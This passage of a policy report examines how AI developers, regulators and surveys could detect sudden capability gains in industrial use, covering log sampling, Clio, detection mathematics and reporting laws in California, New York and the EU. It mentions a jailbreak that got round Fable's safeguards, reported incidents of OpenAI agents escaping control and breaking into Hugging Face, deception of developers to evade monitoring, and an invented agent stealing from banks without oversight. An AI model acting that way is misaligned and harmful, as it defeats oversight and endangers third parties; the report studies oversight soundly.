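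Resellers can also keep a developer from seeing how its model is used. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when customers use Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS normally stores their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review what the automated checks flag, but AWS doesn't share the stored content with Anthropic. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new system have full zero data retention on Bedrock until December 31, 2026.

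| How a company uses the model | Who holds the content | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default terms | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets only the type and severity of alerts |
| Fable through Anthropic's API, 30-day terms | Anthropic | Anthropic's programs, and a few approved staff in cases such as flagged content |
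| Fable with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | Anthropic's programs and the customer's staff |
| Fable 5.1 through Bedrock, 30-day terms | AWS | AWS |
| An open-weight model on private machines | The customer | The customer |

When a company runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, nobody outside the company sees how it is used. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. A firm with a good verifier and private data could still achieve a great deal with one.

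A company that holds the records also may not be checking them for capability gains. The programs that check Anthropic's enterprise traffic look for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. An agent that found a month's worth of chip bugs overnight would probably set off none of these checks, so Anthropic would delete the evidence under the 30-day terms before anyone had a reason to read it.

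### How Clio summarises millions of conversations

A developer can also study its records in bulk without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its language, its length and the task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out private information.
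2. Software turns each description of a task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to another list when the two descriptions have similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then groups the conversations into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
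5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks, which analysts can explore as a map.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

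Anthropic also runs Clio for safety investigations, where it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. The company knew it could not have anticipated every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model used a computer. This is close to the sampling that could reveal an industrial jump, although Anthropic was looking for harmful use rather than unexpected skill.

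The privacy rules that make Clio acceptable would hide a rare gain. If one conversation in 50,000 showed the gain, a sample of a million would contain about 20 such conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Clio would drop even a larger cluster if it all came from one company, because it also requires a minimum number of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential behaviour. The safety runs avoid the size limits, but they cover only some API traffic and exclude trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

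### What usage reports would miss

Anthropic publishes results from this kind of analysis in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The first reports had little on industry, and the results in the Clio paper left out business customers. In September 2025, Anthropic added to the index a large share of the traffic that reaches its API directly. Coding and office administration made up an even larger share of tasks in that traffic than in the chat product.

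The January 2026 report came closer to measuring capability, because Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge from each transcript how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. But a transcript often ends before anyone knows whether the work was good. A circuit that looks finished in the conversation may later fail a timing check, and one that later proves far better than the engineers' own design may look like any other completed task.

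For its June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with a small daily sample and sorted the main output of each conversation into more than 30 categories, including documents, explanations, apps and scripts. A better script for checking a chip would still be counted as a script, so the categories would not show the improvement. Anthropic also counted tokens and rated autonomy from 1 to 5, which could show engineers handing over longer jobs. That might be a sign of a gain, but a price cut or a new product could have the same effect.

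Daily sampling is good at detecting changes in what people ask for. Tax conversations, for example, were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A jump in usefulness might cause a similar surge, but only after news spread among engineers that a task had become possible, so a company that kept its method secret would not cause one.

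Agent sessions also record less human reaction than chats do. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. If engineers use agents this way, a reviewer will seldom have a remark such as "this beats our best design" to help judge the result.

The problem is worse when a company's software makes the requests. A search like AlphaEvolve's makes thousands of separate calls, each for a small change to a program, and a reviewer can see the improvement only by looking at the calls in sequence, because each one looks ordinary. A reviewer looking for gains should therefore sample whole projects, for example everything one account did in a week, and look at any scores that the customer's software puts in its prompts.

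### A model of detection

Better coverage makes detection more likely, but how much more depends on where the coverage is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically for formal tests. The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity, *y*. AI systems have reached some true level, *y*ₜ, that nobody observes directly. The tests' sensitivity at each level, *k*(*y*), is higher where there are more good tests. Evaluators estimate *y*ₜ as the highest level that any test has detected.

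The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so a test for a level above *y*ₜ always finds nothing. If *y*\* is the threshold that matters, the chance of detecting that AI has crossed it is

1 − exp(−∫ *k*(*y*) d*y*),

where the integral runs from *y*\* to *y*ₜ. It adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the true level. With a constant sensitivity *k*, it is simply *k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*).

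In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. With *k* = 2, evaluators detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. With *k* = 0.5, the average delay is about 1.5 steps, and there is an 8% chance that they still have not detected it when danger reaches 10. Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing becomes about 9% for the better-funded evaluators (*k* = 2) and 41% for the others. If the threshold is also in this poorly tested range, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time.

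Good tests of other abilities don't reveal industrial abilities that no test covers, which is an argument for spending even a small amount on those gaps. Bova and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluators with a fixed budget should divide it between dangers near the current estimate and more severe ones, because concentrating on either leaves them open to surprise.

The model's weakest assumption for this purpose is that capability lies on a single scale. A system can be skilled at chip design but not at handling viruses, or the reverse. Bova and colleagues also warn that real sensitivities are hard to work out from published evaluations. The model is therefore useful for comparing ways of spending a budget, but not for estimating how likely anyone is to detect a danger today.

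### How many sessions?

Sampling real use has simpler mathematics. Suppose a share *r* of all sessions shows the gain, and a reviewer who reads such a session recognises it with probability *s*. One randomly chosen session then leads to a detection with probability *rs*. If sessions are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail to do so is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is

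1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

To reach 95%, *n* must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *rs*), which is close to 3/(*rs*) when *rs* is small. So the sample must be large enough for reviewers to expect about three detections.

If one session in 50,000 shows the gain and reviewers recognise it in 60% of the sessions where it appears, *rs* is 0.000012 and they need to read about 250,000 sessions. At ten minutes per session, that would take one person about 21 working years. A program like Clio could process the same number for about $122 at the 2024 price, though today's long agent sessions would cost more.

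Now suppose that all the sessions showing the gain are in chip design, which makes up 0.5% of traffic. One in 250 chip design sessions then shows the gain, and reviewers need to check only about 1,250 of them, which would take one person about five weeks. The random sample of 250,000 also contained about 1,250 chip design sessions. The other 248,750 added nothing to the chance of finding this gain, but they would have been useful if it had appeared in another industry.

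Finding the chip design sessions requires a classifier, which will make mistakes. If it finds 80% of the chip design sessions and wrongly includes 0.5% of all other sessions, more than half the sessions it selects will be about something else. Reviewers would then need to read about 2,800 sessions instead of 1,250. That is still about 90 times fewer than with random sampling, if the classifier finds the sessions that show the gain as often as it finds other chip design sessions. It might find them less often, because it could fail to recognise an unusual new method as chip design.

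The value of *s* matters as much as the size of the sample, and nobody has measured it. If reviewers recognise one in ten such sessions instead of six in ten, they need to read six times as many sessions. Reviewers who don't know that a result would have taken experts a month may also miss its importance every time, whereas the formula treats each reading as an independent chance to recognise the gain. If there is a 60% chance that the team has the necessary knowledge, no sample size can raise the chance of detection above 60%. Adding an experienced chip engineer to the team could then improve detection more than reading another million sessions.

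False alarms add work. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of ordinary chip design sessions, the sample of 1,250 produces about 25 false flags along with the three real ones. In the random sample, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 250 false flags. Specialists would still have to check whether the real gains are dangerous.

Reviewers might also want to see a gain twice before raising an alarm, since one impressive session could be luck. For a 95% chance of at least two detections, the expected number of detections must rise from 3 to about 4.7, which increases the targeted sample from 1,250 to about 2,000 sessions. That seems a modest amount of extra work to avoid an embarrassing false alarm.

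Evidence from sampling can be added to evidence from formal tests because, when *rs* is small, (1 − *rs*)ⁿ is almost equal to e^(−*nrs*), which has the same form as the chance of a miss in Bova's model. If the evaluators with a 41% chance of missing the crossing could also expect three detections from sampling, and the two methods failed independently, their chance of a miss would fall to about 2%. It would fall by much less if the sampling team shared the evaluators' ideas about what to look for.

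### The time between samples

Sampling can't detect a gain that appears between samples until the next one is taken. The January Economic Index report used conversations from November 2025, and the March report by Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 5 to 12. An ability that first appeared in December would have gone unsampled for about two months, and the public would have waited another 40 days for the report.

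If samples are *T* months apart and each has probability *p* of detecting a gain that has already appeared, the average delay before detection is *T*(1/*p* − ½), plus the time the review takes. This assumes a gain is equally likely to appear at any point between two samples, so the first sample comes *T*/2 months after it on average. With one large sample every three months and *p* = 0.95, the average delay is about 1.7 months plus review time.

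Spreading the same work over the three months catches a jump sooner. If reviewers read some sessions every day and can expect three detections per quarter, they wait an average of one month for the first. Anthropic's change to daily sampling would let it detect gains faster with little extra work, if it decides to look for them. The advantage disappears unless analysts also look at the results every day.

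All these figures assume that *r* stays constant, but a gain probably begins with one team and spreads, so *r* would be smallest in the first weeks, when a warning would be most useful. Also, if reviewers learn in March what they should have been looking for in January, a developer that keeps logs for only 30 days can't go back and check.

### Six ways to look

Reading logs is only one way to sample real use. The table compares it with five others, using illustrative costs.

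| Design | Cost | Privacy risk | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of logs | 250,000 sessions, or 21 working years by hand | High, and spread over all users | Companies whose logs nobody outside can see |
| Heavier sampling of chosen industries | 1,250 to 2,800 sessions per industry | High for the chosen companies | Industries that nobody chose |
| Standing panel of companies | Staff time at every member, every month | Moderate, with limits set by contract | Companies outside the panel |
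| Retests with customers' own scaffolds | About $20,000 of computing per company per round, plus engineers' time | Low if only scores leave the company | Abilities outside the fixed set of tasks |
| Secret tasks from companies | Weeks of experts' time and a secure place to test | Moderate, because a task can reveal a project | What customers add after release |
| Surveys of practitioners | About 1,000 replies per industry | Low, apart from breaches of confidentiality | Gains that people misjudge or may not discuss |

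Developers could start reviewing logs immediately, on the traffic they can see. Covering twenty industries the size of chip design would take 1,250 sessions per industry, or 25,000 in total, a tenth as many as the random sample. A sensible plan would also include a small random sample, because sampling only chosen industries would repeat the mistake of testing only for known threats.

A standing panel would be a group of companies that agree to report regularly on the same questions, such as how long a typical verification job takes with and without AI. Regular reports make a jump easier to recognise, since each member's new figures can be compared with its own earlier trend. But panels are small. If one company in 100 has the gain, a panel of 30 has only a 26% chance of including such a company, and it would take about 300 members to reach 95%. Once the gain has spread to one company in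 ten, the panel of 30 has a 96% chance. A panel is therefore better at confirming that a gain has spread than at finding its first appearance. Companies with the most to hide are also unlikely to join, so members may differ from other companies.

Retests deal most directly with the problem of recognition, because a verifier would score the results and no outsider would have to judge whether a circuit was impressive. A company would set aside perhaps 100 of its own past problems and run each new model on them with its own scaffold and verifier. If the success rate rose from 20% to 40%, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so 100 problems are enough to detect such a doubling. Running the old and new models once on each problem, at $100 an attempt, would cost $20,000. The company could limit its report to the two percentages, which reveal little about its designs.

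The company should also retest when it changes its scaffold, even if the model stays the same. Retests can miss a jump because the company chooses the problems. A model that had learned to do something entirely new might score no higher on last year's work, and a company whose model solved all 100 problems would need harder ones.

Secret tasks would instead bring industry's problems to the developer. Companies would give a trusted tester problems that have never been public, and the tester would try each new model on them before release. Problems that a company's own engineers had failed to solve would be especially useful, because solving one would show that the model had surpassed them. But each task can reveal what a company is working on, and it stops being a useful test if the answer leaks into training data. The method would give early warning of gains that come with a new model, but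 not of gains that a customer creates later.

### Asking the engineers

Surveys can reach people whose logs nobody else can see, including those who use open-weight models on private machines. In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey of Claude users that asks what share of their work AI could do entirely by itself, now and in 12 months. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share in a year.

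A jump in one industry would hardly show up in answers to such broad questions. If 0.5% of respondents were chip designers, there would be fewer than 50 of them, and a large change in their answers would barely move the average. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR found that experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A more specific question might work better, such as whether AI had recently solved a problem that the respondent's team had tried and failed to solve. Suppose one chip engineer in 200 has seen this and half of those would report it. A survey of 1,000 engineers would then have a 92% chance of getting at least one report. The engineers could describe the kind of problem without naming the chip, and an investigator could follow up with a retest. The survey would also get many false reports, since engineers could easily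 mistake one surprising success for a new ability.

Linking answers to sessions, as Anthropic did, could help separate the two. An investigator would read, with permission, only the sessions of people who said they had seen something new. This would combine the engineer's knowledge of what is hard with a record of what the model did, but it would again exclude anyone whose records stay private.

### Customers who leave

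Any review that companies dislike gives them a reason to go elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that several large technology companies have limited their use of advanced models to protect intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, describes companies turning to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. These reports don't show how many left because of the retention rules, but Anthropic changed those rules within six months of introducing them. By November 23, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

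Sampling can't detect gains at companies that move to private machines to avoid review. Suppose five chip companies are equally likely to be the first with a dangerous gain, and two of them move. A sample with a 95% chance of detecting a gain at any of the remaining three then has only a 57% chance overall, and reading more sessions can raise this to 60% at most. The real chance could be lower, because the companies with the most valuable methods have the strongest reason to leave.

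If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind, a firm that switches to one gives up that much progress, and its rivals may not. Testers can download the same model without anyone's permission and try it with their own scaffolds and verifiers. They would miss whatever the firm had added from its private data, but they would learn about the model it started with.

Reviews that keep the content with the customer would drive fewer companies away. The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic already let a program examine a customer's records without showing them to the developer's staff. The same kind of program could count the sessions in which an agent beat the customer's previous best score, and return only the count. Both companies' published descriptions discuss using the technology to look for misuse and for agents that exceed their authority, but neither mentions using it to look for gains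 in capability.

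## What must companies disclose now, and what does that miss?

The main AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union put their reporting duties on the companies that develop the largest models. A business that buys such a model and finds it can do something dangerous has no duty under these laws to tell anyone. The developer usually has to report only after serious harm, although in the EU it may have to revise its safety report sooner if a customer discovers a dangerous capability.

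### An invented case

Suppose a chip company in California buys access to a large developer's model and builds an agent around it, using its own simulators and years of bug reports. On March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the agent can work out how to extract secret keys from chips that other companies have already sold. The developer's tests had not shown any such ability. The agent has not attacked anyone. The engineers tell the developer on March 8.

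So far this is a capability finding, meaning evidence that a system could do something dangerous. An incident is an event in which something has gone wrong, such as the agent using its method to rob a bank. A finding is more useful as a warning because the chipmakers still have time to respond, but nearly all the deadlines in these laws start with an incident.

### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers". According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous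 calendar year.

The chip company could be far richer than that and still be exempt, because it didn't train the model. Fine-tuning the model probably wouldn't change this, since the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. A chipmaker that trained its own frontier model would have the same duties as any other developer.

SB 53 requires several disclosures from a large frontier developer:

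- **A safety framework.** It publishes on its website how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- **Transparency reports.** When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as this report.
- **Summaries on internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
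- **Incident reports.** It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

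Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

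The chip company's discovery fits none of these, so the developer has no incident to report. The summaries on internal use don't cover it either, because a customer's use is not internal to the developer. The developer doesn't owe another transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model, and that report would mention the finding only if the developer had included it in a risk assessment. After March 8 the developer could stay silent, but continuing to tell the public that the model had no such ability would be risky, because frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

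Even a disastrous attack might not count under SB 53. If criminals directed the agent step by step and stole $2 billion, a person would have been overseeing it throughout, and expert-level help counts only when it concerns the listed weapons. If the agent acted alone but stole $900 million, the loss would be too small. In the bill's preamble, legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but they adopted a much narrower definition.

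*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold.

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The chip company could send one voluntarily, but the form requires an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and its event doesn't qualify. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law has no similar provision for the summaries on internal use. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Only the attorney general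 can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do more to help findings get reported. They cover only those employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. The protections would not cover the chip company's engineers, or even most engineers who design chips at an AI developer.

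If the developer had instead made the discovery while designing its own chip, as OpenAI might have done with Jalapeño, it would have to include any assessment of the risk in its next summary for the state. With quarterly summaries, a finding made at a random time would be reported about six weeks later on average. The 42 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could have fallen entirely between two summaries.

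### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with legislators, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word.

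But developers have much less time to report. They must notify a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. As in California, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Large developers must also send New York's office summaries on internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer can set a different schedule itself. New York's office may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. The office's first annual report is due in 2028.

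Large developers must also register with the office. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the office will publish a list of those that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The list will help regulators see which companies the law covers, but the chip company won't be on it. Neither the chip company nor the developer would have to report the chip company's discovery in New York.

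Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties or show compliance in another way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the relevant part of the Code, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of that part.

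The chapter applies to providers of models, not to companies that build systems with them, so the chip company again has no duty. But a provider's risk assessments should consider how customers will use a model, including the software they may integrate it into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee. A provider could foresee that chip companies would connect a model to simulators, but could hardly foresee what one company's private bug reports would add.

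Before placing a model on the market, a provider sends the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report covers how the provider identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The report also describes the model itself, under Measure 7.1 of the Code. Providers also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. The AI Office could compare a sudden capability gain with that estimate.

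The Code is more useful than the American laws for the chip company's finding because it requires providers to update a Model Report that has gone out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. Examples include access to new tools and more computing power at run time. If the developer accepted on March 8 that the agent showed a serious new risk, it would have to repeat its full risk assessment and report the result to the AI Office, even though nobody had been harmed.

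But the developer decides whether the change is material, and the chip company doesn't have to tell the developer what it found. The Code mainly requires information to go the other way, from developers to companies. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, developers give documentation to companies that plan to build on their models, and to the AI Office on request.

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents, and Measure 9.3 sets the reporting deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a provider must report if a model caused, or is reasonably suspected of having caused, a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a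 final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Providers must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The chip company could report its finding through such a channel, but it would be volunteering information that the channel wasn't designed to collect.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to use the information it received. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody was assigned to monitor developments at the frontier. The office would need someone with time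 and specialist knowledge to assess an updated Model Report about an unfamiliar chip-design ability.

### From finding to attack

Now suppose the agent uses its method, without human oversight, to steal $1.5 billion from banks in New York and Europe, and the developer discovers this on March 20. Nobody is in physical danger. The table shows the developer's duties in each case. The chip company has no duties in any of them.

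| Rule | After the finding on March 1 | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No separate report | Report by April 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No separate report | Report by March 23 |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated Model Report, if the developer judges the change material | Report by March 25 for a serious cybersecurity breach, or by March 22 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |

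Officials would get the news 12 days sooner under New York's deadline than under California's. But the engineers had known about the ability for 19 days before the developer discovered the theft, and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents would not reduce that delay.

### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), as they stood in January 2026. They focused on internal deployment, which they define as use of a system only inside the organisation that developed it. This definition excludes a customer's agent, but much of their analysis still applies to one.

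It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. In both California and New York, a large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The EU rules seem to cover most internal models that a company integrates into working systems, with an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research, though nobody has tested the boundaries. AIREA would prohibit developers from deploying models that don't comply, but it counts a model as deployed only once people outside the company have access, so a developer could use a noncompliant model internally without breaking that prohibition.

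The rules also rely on assessments at particular times, while companies can change their internal systems every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, but if the developer judged each change too small to matter, it would not have reported any of them. A chip company that improved its scaffold every week could make similar gains without reporting them, and it doesn't have to do the initial assessment.

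Regulators also have little independent information. When a company releases a product, users, researchers, journalists and competitors learn something about it, but an internal system produces no such evidence. A regulator may have the power to demand code or test results, but it needs to know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York's register will identify the large developers but not the systems they use internally. The summaries developers send to both states don't have to include the underlying test data, so officials can't easily check them.

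Kwon and Casper contrast this with the nuclear industry, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit detailed plans before they test a drug on people. The comparison applies less well to AI developers' customers, because a regulator can put inspectors in a few dozen power stations but not in every company that has connected a model to its own software. But customers are somewhat easier to observe than internal systems, because a developer or cloud provider often holds records of what those customers do.

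One remedy they consider is to base reporting duties on what a system does, such as important work a company relies on or tasks with access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on companies to describe their systems honestly. A reporting threshold based on the total computing power a system uses would be easier to verify but a poor guide to danger. The chip company might find its method in a few hours, while a harmless customer service agent could use far more computing over a year. They also consider requiring companies to keep logs that auditors can check and to submit test data instead of summaries.

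The paper analyzes legal texts, so it shows where a gain could go unreported but not how often this happens. It appeared before the EU could enforce its rules for these models and before the RAISE Act took effect. Regulators may still clarify some terms through guidance.

### Should the law cover findings?

California's legislators deliberately limited SB 53, partly to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by having developers produce evidence that can inform later laws.

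Requiring companies to report every surprising result would also have drawbacks. In the earlier example of a screen for dangerous gains, only about one flag in seven was correct, even though the screen caught most of the real dangers. Companies afraid of penalties would probably report even weaker signs, and the Office of Emergency Services would need chip designers and chemists to sort through them. These are good reasons not to require reports from every business that uses AI. The case for exempting a developer that has received a credible finding from a customer is weaker, because there are few such developers and they employ people who can assess the finding.

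Pressure to widen California's SB 53 has grown since the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. California sued the company on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the allegation is true, officials learned of most of these events by investigating, and still don't know enough to analyse them.

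Two days later, the governor published recommendations for new legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Independent testing during deployment could cover a customer's agent if the testers examined systems as customers use them. The announcement doesn't mention requiring customers to report what they find.

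### Washington

At the federal level, AI companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

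Outsiders cannot yet judge how closely auditors will look at what customers discover. An auditor could check whether a developer has a procedure for handling a warning like the chip company's, but the chip company itself has made no commitment. Nvidia is an exception because it designs both chips and AI models, so a discovery by its own engineers might fall within an audit.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4.

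Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. That might lead to better tests, but the approval would come before the chip company built its agent. The main provisions of these bills would not require a customer to report a capability it discovered.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to reaching one. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a warning from a customer. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a reason to ask customers about dangerous behaviour. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until mid-2028.

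## What reporting scheme would reveal gains earlier, and would companies take part?

An office that accepted reports from any company could learn of a dangerous capability weeks before today's laws would reveal it. But most published proposals cover only AI developers, and an industrial customer would have strong legal and commercial reasons not to report. Aviation and software security have reporting schemes that work, mainly because people gain something by reporting or lose something by staying silent.

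### The warning of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government acted on a warning about two AI models that had just gone on sale, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using them. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. The order threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

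The order did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company the order restricted, and a small demonstration doesn't show what experts could do with the method.

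The warning seems to have come from another company. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak and that Jassy told the Treasury Secretary about it himself. Amazon is not a typical customer, because it invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models.

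The government first let trusted cyber defenders regain access to Mythos 5 (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, June 27, 2026). It then lifted the export controls, and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models (Iowa Public Radio, *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are back on the market*, 2026).

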